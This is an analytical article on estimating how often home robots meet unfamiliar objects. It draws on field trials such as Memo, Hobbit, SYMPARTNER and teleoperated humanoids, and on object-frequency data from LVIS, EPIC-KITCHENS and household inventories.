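This reliability makes the failure share harder to measure. The 785 attempts produced seven failures. If analysis traced two of them to a kind of garment the policy had never trained on, the failure share would be 29%, with a 95% interval from 8% to 64%. When a robot is this reliable, its developers need thousands of attempts to learn what causes the remaining failures, or they have to count unfamiliar objects directly.

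In the fall of 2026, Sunday put Memo into 20 homes for several weeks. Zhou (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, reports that the company chose the households from its waiting list and did not train Memo further for any of them. Memo handled 1,860 garments in 121 folding sessions, about 15 per session. It needed no remote control for 99.8% of the working time.

In one respect this is the most useful trial in this section, because families used the robot in their own homes for several weeks and presumably chose the laundry themselves, rather than an evaluator choosing it. But the headline figure of 99.8% is the share of time the robot ran without help. It doesn't measure how often the robot met something it didn't recognize, or how often it succeeded, since a badly folded shirt doesn't count toward the other 0.2%.

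The 0.2% could still represent a fair number of interventions. Zhou says the average intervention lasted less than three minutes. If a session lasted about an hour, which is a guess, the interventions added up to about 15 minutes, so there were at least five of them in 121 sessions. The reason for each would be more useful than the percentage, because one might be a tangled strap and another a kind of garment that the robot had never handled.

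Laundry is also only a small part of what a home contains. A folding robot handles hundreds of different garments but rarely anything other than cloth, and the exceptions, such as a pen or a battery left in a pocket, may be hard for it to see. A low rate of trouble with laundry is therefore poor evidence of how often a robot that also clears the kitchen counter would have trouble.

Sunday has proposed a reporting standard called Solve, which covers how reliably a robot performs, over what range of conditions, and how much extra work each new place requires. A description of those conditions could naturally include the kinds of objects the robot met and which of them were missing from its training data. None of the trials below comes with such a list.

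| Trial | Who chose the objects | Were they new to the robot? | Can we compute a failure share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dobb-E | The researchers, mostly from what each home contained | No, the robot trained on them in the same home | No, and most novelty was gone before the test |
| Robot Utility Models | The researchers, within five tasks | Yes, but mostly new examples of familiar kinds | No, the average success rate does not show causes |
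| π0.5, unfamiliar objects | The company | Yes, including new kinds, though web pictures may show them | Roughly 77% for the version without web data, but not for the full version |
| Helix 2.5 | The company, except for the furniture | Yes, compared with the task data; unknown for Index | No, there are 183 failures but no counts by cause |
| ACT-2 tests | The company, from nine types of clothing | The homes were new; the novelty of each garment is unknown | No, and seven failures would be too few for a useful estimate |
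| Memo in 20 homes | Presumably the families | Unknown | No, the results give time without help instead of failures |

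## Robots in daily use: vacuum cleaners, care robots and the first humanoids

Most trials so far lasted a few hours per home, and researchers or companies chose much of what the robot met. A robot that stays for weeks also meets things nobody put there for a test, such as a visitor's shoes, a chair in the wrong place or a charger cable across the hallway. Robot vacuums have by far the most such exposure. Hart (2026), in *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean*, cites International Federation of Robotics figures showing that makers shipped tens of millions of robot vacuums in 2025, while only about 7,000 humanoids were in industrial and professional use. Care robots have spent weeks in a few dozen private homes and left more detailed records. Humanoids have only just begun to visit paying customers.

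### How a vacuum cleaner avoids things it cannot name

A robot vacuum cleaner with a front camera has three main ways to detect an obstacle. Its bumper is a sprung shell that closes a switch when the robot touches something firm, and the robot then backs off. Depth sensors measure how far away things are, often with a spinning laser for walls and furniture and a second sensor at the front for lower objects. A classifier, the only one of the three that names the obstacle, is a neural network that compares the camera image with a fixed list of classes. Each class can have its own rule, so the robot can keep well away from pet waste but clean right up to a table leg.

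How a robot vacuum handles an object outside its class list depends mostly on the object's shape. A toy drum is tall enough for the depth sensors to detect, so the robot drives around it. A ribbon lies too flat for most depth sensors and is too light to press the bumper. If the classifier has no class for ribbons, the robot drives over it, and the ribbon may wind around the brush. Pet waste is notorious because it is low and soft, and a robot that misses it spreads it through the house.

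A missing object class therefore matters a great deal for flat or soft things and very little for most tall ones. Missing classes are also hard to find in a robot's log. The robot that drove around the drum records an ordinary obstacle, and the one that caught the ribbon records a jammed brush. A reader can't tell from either entry that the classifier had no class for the object.

### What a count of obstacle classes leaves out

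iRobot's first models with a camera, such as the Roomba 980 of 2015, used it to keep track of where they were. In 2021 the company launched the Roomba j7+, whose front camera also looks for obstacles, and advertised that it could avoid cords and pet waste. By 2025, Roborock advertised 108 types of obstacle for its Saros 10R, and Dreame advertised more than 200 for its X50 Ultra. These are the makers' own figures, and the makers share no rule for what counts as a type. One company can count slippers, sneakers and sandals as three types where another counts shoes as one.

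Even with a common rule, a longer list would not have to mean fewer accidents. The share of obstacles that the classifier recognizes is

$$\text{coverage} = \sum_i p_i r_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of obstacles on real floors that belong to class $i$, and $r_i$ is the fraction of those that the robot recognizes in time. Suppose one cleaner has five classes that make up 75% of the obstacles in a home and recognizes 90% of them. Its coverage is about 68%. Another has 200 classes that make up 90% of the obstacles but recognizes only 70% of them, for a coverage of 63%. (These numbers are invented.) The advertised count gives neither $p_i$ nor $r_i$.

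Independent tests can measure $r_i$ for the objects that testers lay out, typically cords, socks and imitation pet waste. They can't measure $p_i$, because the testers choose what is on the floor. A maker with millions of connected robots is in a better position to estimate $p_i$, but a tally of obstacles avoided would leave out anything the robots failed to detect, such as the ribbon. The maker would need people to look at a random sample of camera images, with the owners' consent, and name everything on the floor.

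Owners also affect the count. Someone who has had to cut a charger cable out of a brush will probably pick up the cables before the next run, so if a robot rarely jams, the reason may be that its owner tidies up first.

Robot vacuum cleaners don't have to identify objects such as socks and put them where they belong, which limits what their record can show about other robots. Vincze and Bajones make a similar point in *What a Year of Trials with a Mobile Robot in User Homes*, where they separate out studies of small household robots as studies of single-task machines. Their own robot had an arm and many tasks.

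### Hobbit: three weeks in each of 18 homes

Between April and August 2015, research teams in Austria, Greece and Sweden tested a robot called Hobbit in the homes of 18 people aged 75 or older who lived alone. Hobbit had wheels, one arm, a touchscreen and depth cameras. It could pick things up from the floor, fetch objects, follow its user, check for falls and play music. Each person kept it for three weeks and used it as they liked.

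Bajones (2023), in *Enabling Long-term Human-Robot Interaction*, gives the number of days on which each function worked, based on checks during home visits, users' phone calls about problems, and the robot's logs. Leaving out the days for setting up and the days when the robot was switched off, the robots were in use for 268 days. Adding the two phases of the trial together gives these totals:

| Function | Days fully working | Days partly working | Days not working |
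|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to a chosen place | 183 | 61 | 24 |
| Emergency functions | 155 | 82 | 31 |
| Follow the user | 40 | 31 | 197 |
| Learn a new object | 28 | 211 | 29 |
| Pick up an object from the floor | 14 | 87 | 167 |
| Bring an object | 0 | 105 | 164 |

(The last row adds up to 269 days, so one of its entries must be off by a day.)

Pick-up worked fully on 14 of 268 days, or 5%. Bajones's table gives higher figures, listing pick-up as "fully working" on 23% of days in the first phase and 20% in the second, but it counts each partly working day as half a working day. Vincze, Bajones and colleagues (2016) write in *User Experience Results of Setting Free a Service Robot for Older Adults* that pick-up worked without any difficulty on 18% of 372 days, which is also far more than the daily counts support. Perhaps they also gave some weight to partly working days.

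Unknown kinds of object probably explain little of this, because Hobbit did not need to know what an object was to pick it up. *Log Data Analysis of Long-Term Household Trials* (Bajones, Weiss and Vincze, 2016) describes the process. The user pointed at the floor, and the robot looked for anything between 3 and 10 centimeters in size that weighed no more than half a kilogram. It then searched for a possible grip and afterwards checked the floor again to see whether the object was gone. A garlic press or a pill box was acceptable, but a shoe was too large, regardless of whether the robot's software could recognize it.

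For fetching, by contrast, the robot's vocabulary consisted of the objects its user had taught it. The user put an object on a turntable, the robot built a 3D model of it from several angles, and the user gave it a name. Users started this procedure 76 times, but Bajones and colleagues report that the robot did not store the objects, which is why many users never tried the fetching function. This software fault left practically every object in these homes outside the robot's fetching vocabulary. Designers who plan to have users teach a robot new objects should check that it saves them.

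#### Trips that succeed 98% of the time

Vincze and colleagues report that navigation worked more than 98% of the time, while the table shows that driving to a chosen place worked fully on only 68% of days. Both figures can be right, because the 98% probably refers to individual trips.

The logs contain about 5,700 commands that sent the robot to a user, a place or its charging station, or roughly 20 for each day in use. If each trip succeeds 98% of the time and the trips are independent, the chance of a day without a failed trip is $0.98^{20}$, or 67%. The close match with 68% is partly luck, since users cancelled about half of the calls and some days are missing from the logs. Still, the calculation shows that a robot that rarely fails on any one trip can have at least one failure on about a third of days.

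The same conversion gives a rough rate for missed objects. Vincze and Bajones write that users accepted a 98% success rate in navigation but not a robot that failed to detect an object half the time. Users started 592 pick-ups, or about two per day in use. If that half applies to these pick-ups, Hobbit missed about one object per day. One Austrian household gave 272 of the 592 commands, and without it the rate falls to about two missed objects every three days. This is the closest these trials come to a rate of unrecognized objects, but it depends on a remark that rounds the failure rate to half, and it covers any object the robot missed, including ordinary ones such as pens.

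#### What the logs could not record

The logs cannot improve on this estimate because they do not show how many pick-ups succeeded. Users or the robot cancelled 543 of the 592 pick-ups (92%), but the software also recorded a cancellation whenever a user started another command before the first had finished, or when the robot set off to recharge by itself. The other 49 were logged as completed, but Bajones and colleagues point out that this shows only that the procedure ran to the end, not that the robot had anything in its gripper.

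A software fault also stopped the logging on some robots without alerting anyone. It affected 119 of the trial's 371 days. The team recovered some data for 36 of those days from other files, but the remaining 83 days, or 22% of the trial, have no log.

The log recorded some misread gestures as successful commands, so a count of failures would miss them. In 12 of the 18 homes, the robot recorded "come closer" more often than any other gesture. Many of these entries came from people reaching for the touchscreen, which the robot mistook for the gesture. Bajones and colleagues found such errors only because users complained. They conclude that logs can supplement users' reports but can't replace them.

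### What researchers removed before the trial began

The researchers used real homes, which they selected and prepared. They excluded homes with stairs, high doorsteps, carpets that could not be removed, or pets that moved around freely. In the remaining homes, they sometimes removed carpets and mirrors. Other obstacles were usually cables or furniture in narrow spaces. Cables on the floor are among the most common unexpected obstacles for home robots, but in these homes they were often removed before the first day.

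The robot still had problems in the homes. Vincze and colleagues often found thresholds 25 millimeters high, which the robot could cross only after somebody laid down a ramp. Some doors were 60 to 70 centimeters wide, which left the 56-centimeter-wide robot only 4 to 14 centimeters of clearance. A few shelves stuck out just above the bumper, so the robot could hit them without triggering the bumper. People moved their chairs during the day, so a fixed position for approaching the user was soon out of date.

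Correctly labelling the objects would not have prevented these failures. The robot needed larger wheels to cross the thresholds and a slimmer body to fit through the doors. It also needed a second bumper to deal with the shelf, as Vincze and colleagues suggest, and an updated map to account for the moved chair. The failures are good evidence that ordinary homes contain situations the designers did not plan for, but they would add almost nothing to a count of unknown objects, because the things involved are all of familiar kinds.

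Only one user ended the trial because of the robot's behavior. Hobbit had twice driven out of its charging station for no apparent reason, and after the second time the user no longer felt safe. An encounter rate would not include this event, because it was the user who found the robot's behavior unfamiliar. Yet it led a participant to leave the trial, which the failed pick-ups did not.

### SYMPARTNER: 3,063 hours in 20 apartments

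The German project SYMPARTNER kept better records of time. *Living with a Mobile Companion Robot in your Own Apartment* (Gross, Scheidig and colleagues, 2019) describes its robot, which has no arm and reminds its user of appointments, suggests activities and says good night. Twenty people aged 62 to 94 each had the robot at home for about a week in 2018, with no technician present for five full days. The researchers could restart a crashed program remotely.

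The robots spent 3,063 hours in the apartments and were out of operation for 311 of them, or about 10% of the time. Most failures came from hardware faults or from failing to dock at the charging station. On one uneven floor, for example, the robot rolled away from its charger. Some docking failures may have happened because the robot didn't recognize something and misjudged where the station was, but Gross and colleagues don't break the causes down further.

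The share of time the robot worked varied widely between homes. In one apartment it worked only 39% of the time, which accounted for about 92 of the 311 lost hours. In five others it worked more than 97% of the time. A designer who had tested in only two or three apartments could easily have concluded that downtime was negligible or severe.

The project also counted how often the robot failed to find its user. In 16 of the homes it searched 798 times and failed 178 times (22%), or about 11 times per home in a week. The main causes were furniture that hid the person, such as the back of an armchair, and users who had gone out without the apartment's sensors registering it. Some of the failures were therefore not recognition errors, since the robot correctly found nobody in an empty apartment. A search also counted as unsuccessful if the robot detected somebody but the person did not touch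 it to confirm.

This is a true failure rate, measured per search across a known number of homes. It covers only the detection of people, who are familiar to the robot, so it can't be used to estimate how a robot copes with unfamiliar objects. It still matters for safety, because when a robot checks on somebody who may have fallen, missing a person hidden behind an armchair is more serious than failing to recognize a garlic press.

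SYMPARTNER's team had also prepared the apartments by clearing obstacles lower than 10 centimeters from the robot's path and removing or fastening down carpets with high edges. They excluded participants whose homes had thresholds the robot could not cross. The robot still had trouble in narrow passages and asked to be pushed. Most users took this with good humor and talked to it about its mistakes. Gross and colleagues don't report how often it asked, a figure that would have given a direct count of situations it could not handle.

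They name two problems to solve before a trial of several months. The robot has to recognize its user when other people live in the home or visit often, and it has to cope with furniture that people move. A one-week trial with people who live alone rarely tests whether the robot can recognize its user among others. How often a robot meets an unfamiliar person depends on the household's social life as much as on the software.

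### When the user steers the robot

Several deployments with disabled users leave recognition to the user. *Robots for Humanity* describes three one-week sessions with a Stretch, the same type of robot OK-Robot used, in the home of Henry and Jane Evans. Henry Evans, who has severe motor impairments, steered it remotely to help with his daily activities, and the team changed the controls in response to his feedback. An occupational therapist assisted.

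In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation* (2026), a person with quadriplegia controlled a mobile robot with an arm at home for twelve days. Sleeves on both forearms detected the remaining electrical activity in the muscles and translated it into commands. The tasks included basic daily activities and leisure activities the user had chosen. The software helped with perception, navigation and safety but left the user in control.

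If the user can see the medicine bottle and knows what it is, the robot doesn't need to recognize it to pick it up. A high success rate in such a trial is therefore evidence of how well the controls and the arm work, not of how many objects the robot can recognize. Each of the two trials also took place in only one home, so even a complete log would cover only one family's belongings.

Such trials could still produce an encounter rate with little extra work. An ordinary object detector can run in the background while the user steers, and somebody can later compare its labels with the objects the user handled. The user chooses those objects for real reasons, which avoids a problem that has affected nearly every other trial. A wrong label can't hurt anybody because the robot doesn't act on it.

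### Humanoids with a person on call

The first humanoids for private homes also depend on people, in this case company employees working remotely. The best-known is NEO, which the Norwegian-American company 1X opened for orders in October 2025. According to *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026), it costs $20,000, or $499 a month, and 1X planned to bring it to American homes in late 2026. At first, operators would control it because it could not yet work fully on its own.

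Zhong (2026) writes in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* that 1X's AI does some of NEO's tasks and remote operators do the rest. This gets robots into homes early, where they can collect data. *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?*, from the newsletter itcanthink, explains that when NEO can't do a task, the owner can switch on "Expert Mode" to have an operator take over the robot and do it. The recorded movements then serve as demonstrations for training.

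These accounts contain anecdotes but no figures for how often operators take over. In one video from the launch, NEO took five minutes trying to load three items into a dishwasher, and much of the company's launch footage showed a robot under remote control. Zhong reports that engineers had also programmed or steered some of the movements in a later demonstration. When NEO handles an unfamiliar object in such a clip, such as a grape or a light bulb, viewers can't tell whether the robot or an engineer recognized it.

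In San Francisco, people can hire a humanoid cleaner by the visit. Gatsby sent one to a paying customer in May 2026 and charges $150 per clean, according to Hart. The company does not build its own robots and can send machines from different makers. Tau Robotics began offering a similar service in July for $30 an hour. Its chief executive, Alex Koch, said in ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) that current AI cannot fully control a humanoid, so a person at a central location operates it with help from AI.

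Maxam (2026), in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, adds that this person decides when the robot does a task by itself and when to steer it. Tau usually sends two robots per visit, and customers can book visits of up to three hours, as often as weekly. By December the company also served Los Angeles. Robots from a service like this could soon have worked more hours in more homes than Hobbit did.

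Koch told ABC News that vacuuming already works quite well and that wiping a kitchen counter is feasible. Neither job requires the robot to recognize many kinds of objects, at least once somebody has cleared the counter. Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that the robots could do a useful job of cleaning a house and said that even picking things up from the floor remains difficult. As Goldberg pointed out, prerecorded videos can't settle this disagreement. Records of how many hours the robots work unaided on each chore would help a great deal.

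Sunday's laundry-folding robot Memo needed no remote control for 99.8% of its working time in 20 homes, the only published figure of this kind.

| Source | Exposure | What it yields | Is it a rate of unfamiliar things? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers' lists of obstacle classes | None stated | A number of classes | No, it is not a rate at all |
| Hobbit, daily status | 268 days in 18 homes | 5% of days with pick-up fully working | No, it covers all causes |
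| Hobbit, missed objects | 592 pick-up commands | Very roughly one missed object per day in use | Partly, but it includes familiar kinds |
| SYMPARTNER, downtime | 3,063 hours in 20 homes | 10 hours out of operation per 100 hours | No, mostly docking and hardware |
| SYMPARTNER, searches | 798 searches in 16 homes | 22 unsuccessful per 100 searches | No, it concerns finding the user |
| *Robots for Humanity* and *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control* | Three weeks and 12 days, one home each | Accounts of what one user did | No |
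| NEO, Gatsby and Tau Robotics | Not published | Anecdotes | No |
| Memo | 121 folding sessions in 20 homes | 0.2% of working time under remote control | No, the reasons are missing |

### Turning takeovers into an encounter rate

Operator takeovers are promising to count because each one leaves a record with a time and a video, and someone knows why it happened. However, the number of takeovers per hour differs from the rate at which the robot meets things it does not recognize, because operators sometimes step in for other reasons and sometimes do not step in when the robot meets something unfamiliar.

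Operators also step in for other reasons. A familiar cup may be stuck behind the tap, the robot may be too slow to finish within the customer's three-hour slot, or the company may want another demonstration of a task for its training data. At Tau, the operator decides when to let the robot work alone, so an operator who trusts the robot less would steer it more, even in the same kitchen.

However, many encounters don't lead to a takeover. If operators are only on call, the robot has to request help, and it won't do so when it misidentifies something with high confidence, as when UniTeam's robot mistook the floor for a table. Sometimes the operator lacks the necessary knowledge too. Khurram Javed, a researcher quoted in the newsletter itcanthink, observes that every household has its own set of dishes that can't go in the dishwasher, and that the set changes over time. The robot and the operator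 may both correctly identify a wooden bowl and still put it in the dishwasher, and the log will record a completed task even if the resident finds the bowl cracked.

A company could correct for both problems with a reason for each takeover and an audit of the remaining time. Let $k$ be the number of takeovers that an unfamiliar object or situation caused during $H$ hours in which the robot worked by itself. Somebody then watches $h$ of those hours, chosen at random, and finds $m$ further encounters that did not lead to a takeover. The encounter rate per hour is

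$$\frac{k}{H} + \frac{m}{h}$$

Suppose operators took over 60 times in 100 hours of robot operation, 15 of them because the robot met something unfamiliar. An audit of 10 of those hours finds 3 more unfamiliar encounters that nobody acted on. The estimated rate of unfamiliar encounters is then 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45 per hour, or 45 per 100 hours. Counting every takeover would have given 60, and counting only the takeovers attributed to something unfamiliar would have given 15.

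The audit is the weak part of this estimate. Finding 3 events in 10 hours is compatible with a true rate of about 6 to 88 per 100 hours, so the total could lie between 21 and 103 even if the count of 15 were exact. An audit that found 15 events in 50 hours would narrow the total to between about 32 and 64. It would also need to count the homes, because 100 hours in one apartment are a poor guide to the rate in another.

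To make the result useful to others, the company would have to publish the hours of independent work, the number of homes, the chores, and who started each takeover. It would also have to state which vocabulary it means, because a takeover can expose a gap in the safety rules even when the detector labelled the object correctly.

Reports of how often operators take over from NEO would also need dates, because the rate should fall over the months as 1X trains on recordings of the takeovers. Once an operator has shown NEO how to handle a garlic press and 1X has trained on the recording, the next garlic press is no longer unfamiliar. The rate should fall first for things that many homes have in common. An average over a robot's first year would therefore overstate the rate for its second. The rate can also fall because 1X has told its operators to step in less, so each report would need to include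 the rule that operators followed at the time.

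## How many kinds of objects homes contain, and how rare most of them are

Training on recorded takeovers helps first with things that many homes have in common, so how far the encounter rate can fall depends on how much of a home consists of such things. Researchers can study that share without a robot. Anthropologists have counted the visible objects in a few dozen homes, and computer vision researchers have labeled objects in room scans, kitchen videos and many thousands of photographs.

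### 2,260 things in three rooms

The most detailed count comes from Los Angeles. For *Life at Home in the Twenty-First Century* (Arnold, Graesch and colleagues, 2017), researchers visited the homes of 32 families for a week each between 2001 and 2005. In every family, both parents worked and at least one child was between 7 and 12 years old. The researchers took nearly 20,000 photographs. Trained coders used these to count the visible objects of about 200 types, room by room, estimating the numbers for abundant things such as books and toys.

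The first house, a small one of 980 square feet, had 2,260 objects in two bedrooms and the living room, not counting anything inside drawers, boxes and cabinets or behind other things. The average family had 438 books and magazines, 212 music CDs, 139 toys, 90 DVDs and videotapes, and 39 pairs of shoes in plain sight.

The homes' offices held between 21 and 2,337 visible objects, not counting paper. In the six homes with the most crowded refrigerator doors, the main rooms held an average of 1,448 visible objects, compared with 322 in the seven homes with the barest doors. Even if a robot were equally likely to recognize each object, the number of unfamiliar objects it met per home could therefore vary several times over just because some families own more.

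The 200 types are the coders' working list, not a count of the kinds of things homes contain. But the published lists for single surfaces show how objects divide among kinds. One family's refrigerator had 78 things of 14 kinds on it. Magnets made up 46 of them and calendars 12, while eight kinds, including white boards and take-out menus, had one object each. Those eight were more than half of the kinds but about 10% of the objects. This pattern, in which many kinds are each rare but together make up a noticeable part of the whole, is called a long tail.

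### Where the figure of 300,000 came from

Articles about clutter give a much larger number, 300,000 items in the average American home. Becoming Minimalist, a website about owning less, credits the number to the *LA Times*. The Simplicity Habit's *How Much Stuff Is In the Average American Home?* traces it to a 2014 article in that newspaper, which got it from Regina Lark, a professional organizer. The Simplicity Habit's writer looked for hard data behind the number and found none.

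*Are there 300,000 Things in a Home?*, from Lark's company, Clear Path, gives the rest of the history. Lark remembered reading the number while starting the business after a layoff in 2008, and often used it in talks to find clients. Some colleagues and clients later made informal counts, and Lark concluded from these that a home could hold up to 300,000 things "if you count every little thing". Lark has wondered about doing a proper study but doesn't report having done one.

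The number is very weak evidence because it comes from something Lark once read and can't name. It is also more than 130 times the count for the three rooms in Los Angeles. Even a correct total would help little in estimating how often robots meet unknown objects, because a box of 1,000 staples adds 1,000 objects to a home but only one kind.

### How much the most common kinds cover

Datasets built for training detectors give more information about kinds of objects. LVIS is especially useful because it labels more than 1,000 kinds, while COCO, the more popular dataset that its photographs come from, labels 80. Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019) built LVIS by asking people to name whatever they could find in everyday photographs. In the first 5,000 photographs, the annotators found 977 kinds, and the median kind had nine objects. The less common half of the kinds therefore made up at most 8%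 of the roughly 56,000 objects.

A later version has 1,203 kinds in about 100,000 training photographs. *MosaicFusion* (2023) gives the breakdown:

| Group | Photographs in which each kind appears | Number of kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | More than 100 | 405 |
| Common | 11 to 100 | 461 |
| Rare | 1 to 10 | 337 |

Two thirds of the kinds of object appear in at most one photograph per thousand. Together, these kinds can appear at most 3,370 times, or about once for every 30 photographs.

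The EPIC-KITCHENS recordings come closer to what a robot would handle. Volunteers wore head-mounted cameras while they cooked and cleaned in their own kitchens, then described their actions in their own words. *Scaling Egocentric Vision* (2018) groups the nouns from these descriptions into 331 classes. The researchers later extended the recordings to 100 hours in 45 kitchens and regrouped the nouns into 300 classes. The 228 least common classes together account for 20% of the actions in the training recordings.

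We can use these figures to estimate what share the 50, 100 and 200 most common kinds cover, and for the kitchens they give firm limits. The 72 most common classes cover 80%, and none of the top 50 is rarer than the 22 that follow, so the top 50 must cover at least 50/72 of that 80%, or 56%. The same reasoning gives the other limits in the table.

Dataset Ninja's *LVIS Dataset* gives object counts for the ten most common kinds, which together make up 15% of all its objects. The tenth makes up 0.9%. In Gupta and colleagues' first 5,000 photographs, the median kind made up 0.016% of the objects. For the LVIS estimate, I fitted a smooth curve through these points so that the shares of all the kinds add up to 100%.

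| Most common kinds | Share of handled objects in EPIC-KITCHENS | Share of objects in LVIS photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56% to 78% | About 45% |
| 100 | At least 82% | About 65% |
| 200 | At least 91% | About 85% |

The LVIS column is rough. Dataset Ninja counts 3.5 million objects, well above the 2 million that Gupta and colleagues expected, perhaps because it counts each visible piece of a partly hidden object as a separate object.

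A robot that could recognize the 200 most common kinds of kitchen object would still meet an object of some other kind in up to 9 of every 100 actions. If it handled 50 objects a day, that could be four a day. Lengthening the list helps less and less. In the LVIS image dataset, the first 50 kinds cover about 45% of the objects, the first 100 about 65%, and the first 200 about 85%.

LVIS probably makes the tail look heavier than it is, because Gupta and colleagues saved work by limiting how many photographs they labeled for each frequent kind. In Dataset Ninja's list, tennis rackets, chairs and people each appear in 2,318 to 2,364 photographs, although people are far more common than tennis rackets. The photographs also show much more than homes, and the ten largest kinds include sheep and cars. The kitchen figures don't have these problems, but they cover only one room, and part of the 80%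 is fixtures such as taps and cupboards. I would trust the kitchen column more for a kitchen robot, but I wouldn't trust either column for a robot that tidies a garage.

Researchers often leave out the rarest kinds of objects when they turn such data into a list. Annotators used 607 different labels for ScanNet, a collection of indoor 3D scans. According to *Language-Grounded Indoor 3D Semantic Segmentation in the Wild* (2022), merging near-duplicates left 550 kinds, and the researchers kept the 200 with the most objects. Those 200 became ScanNet200, the source of OK-Robot's label list. The choice makes sense for a benchmark, which needs several examples of everything it tests, but it leaves out the 350 rarest kinds.

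### Rare objects are not always hard to recognize

A detector trained only on LVIS does badly on rare kinds of objects. Gupta and colleagues trained a standard detector in 2019 and measured its average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for finding objects and labeling them correctly. It scored about 28 on frequent kinds and 3 on rare ones. Training it more often on the photographs of rare kinds raised its score on them to 13.

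The pattern can reverse for newer systems, which draw on models already trained on huge numbers of pictures from the web. Some objects that are rare in scans of rooms, such as guitars, are common in those pictures. *Class-agnostic 3D Segmentation by Granularity-Consistent Automatic 2D Mask Tracking* (2025) tested such a system on ScanNet200 without training it on the benchmark's labels. The system scored 10.3 on the least common third of the kinds of objects, 7.4 on the middle third and 6.9 on the most common third.

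All three scores are low, and the comparison is not quite fair to the common kinds. ScanNet200 sorts kinds by how much labeled surface they have, so the most common third includes walls and floors, whose edges the system located poorly. Still, the result agrees with OK-Robot's trials, where mapping failed about equally often for listed and unlisted objects. Recognition depends on how rare an object is in the training data, which household counts only approximate.

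The stand-in should work worst for things people own but seldom photograph. Many homes have a plastic key for bleeding radiators, but it probably appears in very few online pictures, while guitars appear in many.

### Is a garlic press a kind of its own?

Every count so far depends on how finely the researchers divided objects into kinds. The EPIC-KITCHENS researchers filed compound nouns under their last word, so a pizza cutter counts as a "cutter", and a garlic press and a coffee press would both count as a "press". When they regrouped the nouns, the number of classes fell from 331 to 300 even though the footage had nearly doubled. Gupta and colleagues mention a much more finely divided dataset, in which a single expert annotator labeled about 3,000 kinds of objects, surfaces and parts in 25,000 images.

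Kinds can also overlap. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a toy deer, which is both a toy and a deer. They let one object carry several labels, so a detector that labels it "toy" isn't marked wrong. An encounter count needs a similar rule. If a robot's vocabulary contains "toy" but not "deer", the analyst has to decide whether the toy deer is in it, and should write down the rule before looking at the data.

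The refrigerator with 78 objects shows how much the choice of kinds affects the encounter rate. If a robot knows magnets, photographs, calendars and children's art, 12 of the 78 objects are out of its vocabulary, a rate of 15 per 100 objects. If the analyst instead groups everything on paper into a single kind, "paper", which the robot knows, only two magnetic photo frames and the white board remain out of vocabulary. The rate falls to 4 per 100, even though the objects are the same and the robot may not have improved.

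A low encounter rate may only mean that the analyst used broad kinds of objects. Two published rates are comparable only if they use the same list of kinds, or if the finer list can be merged into the coarser one. Kinds are easier to merge later than to split, which is a good reason to log the most specific name first.

### Dividing objects by how to handle them

For safety, it makes sense to put two objects in the same kind if a robot should treat them alike, and in different kinds if confusing them could hurt somebody. A garlic press and a potato masher can share a kind, but a coffee press needs a different one because it may be glass and full of nearly boiling water.

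The catalog for BEHAVIOR-1K, the simulated household benchmark, shows how this division differs from one based on appearance. It lists spray bottles of acetone, ammonia water and air freshener separately. A detector could reasonably label all three "spray bottle", and a robot could grip them the same way. But acetone catches fire easily, so a robot must not leave it beside a lit stove. The catalog also has a separate entry for an allspice shaker, which a robot can treat like most other spice shakers.

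BEHAVIOR's *instrumentality.n.03*, a page of the same catalog, tags each object with some physical properties. For example, the wineglass is "fillable" and the treadmill has a toggle button. An engineer can use such tags to write one rule for everything that can hold liquid. But the tags on that page are for the simulator, so a safety team would have to add its own, such as "sharp", "poisonous", or "small enough for a child to swallow".

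There are probably far fewer ways to handle household objects than names for them, so grouping them by handling should shorten the tail of rare categories. A robot that has never seen a gravy boat can still handle it correctly if it can tell that the object is breakable and may be full. The tail doesn't disappear, because some properties are invisible. Ammonia water and air freshener can come in nearly identical bottles, and a mug of hot tea looks much like a mug of cold tea, so a robot may put a familiar-looking object in the wrong handling group with high confidence.

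The number of 3D models of an object in the catalog doesn't indicate how common that object is. The catalog has 13 apples, three alarm clocks and one Allen wrench because those are the models its designers needed or could get.

### What photographs leave out

Photographs mostly show what people leave in the open. Arnold and colleagues suspect that the garages in their study held two or three times as many things as the coders could count, since boxes and bins hid the rest. They gave up counting clothes accurately because most were in closed dressers or packed closets.

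This gap matters more for safety than for the total. Many families keep medicines, bleach and sharp tools in cupboards or drawers so that children can't see or reach them. A count of visible objects will therefore miss some of the most dangerous things in the home, and a robot that puts away groceries or dishes will open those cupboards. The kitchen recordings are better here, because the camera films whatever the person takes out. But they cover only a few days per volunteer, so drain cleaner used twice a year would seldom appear.

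Scans can also miss small objects. *ScanNet++*, which describes a sharper successor to ScanNet, notes that the original ScanNet scans were too coarse for people to recognize and label small objects easily. Such a scan may not show a button battery on a carpet that a toddler could find.

Published frequency tables also tend to undercount the odder rare objects, because annotators remove some of them. LVIS counted a kind of object only if it was on a list of nouns and two people agreed on its name. Halfway through the project, Gupta and colleagues checked 1,415 kinds by hand and dropped about 18% of them, mostly because the examples did not look enough alike. This removed about 10% of the labeled objects. That is sensible for training a detector, but a robot in a home will still meet objects that people couldn't agree on or that look like nothing else in their category.

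The project's second batch of 38,500 photographs added 83 kinds of objects that were not in the first. The next section covers Good-Turing estimates and Heaps' law, which can be used to forecast how many new kinds will appear, based on counts like this.

### Children, purchases and seasons

An inventory also goes out of date. Arnold and colleagues' data suggest that each new child increases a family's possessions by about 30% during the preschool years alone. Many of the new things are toys, and what a robot should do with a toy changes as the child grows. Small plastic bricks are harmless in a ten-year-old's room until a baby starts crawling there, and then a robot that already recognizes the bricks needs a different rule for them.

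Families bring home new things every week. Arnold and colleagues report that companies introduce 10,000 processed foods a year in the United States. Nearly all of these must be unseen instances of familiar kinds, such as another brand of cereal, so they test a robot's ability to cope with new packaging more than with new kinds of object. New kinds arrive more slowly, but they accumulate over twenty years. The Los Angeles families owned hundreds of CDs and videotapes, which few families would buy today. A list of household objects from those years would probably not include vapes, which must be kept away from toddlers.

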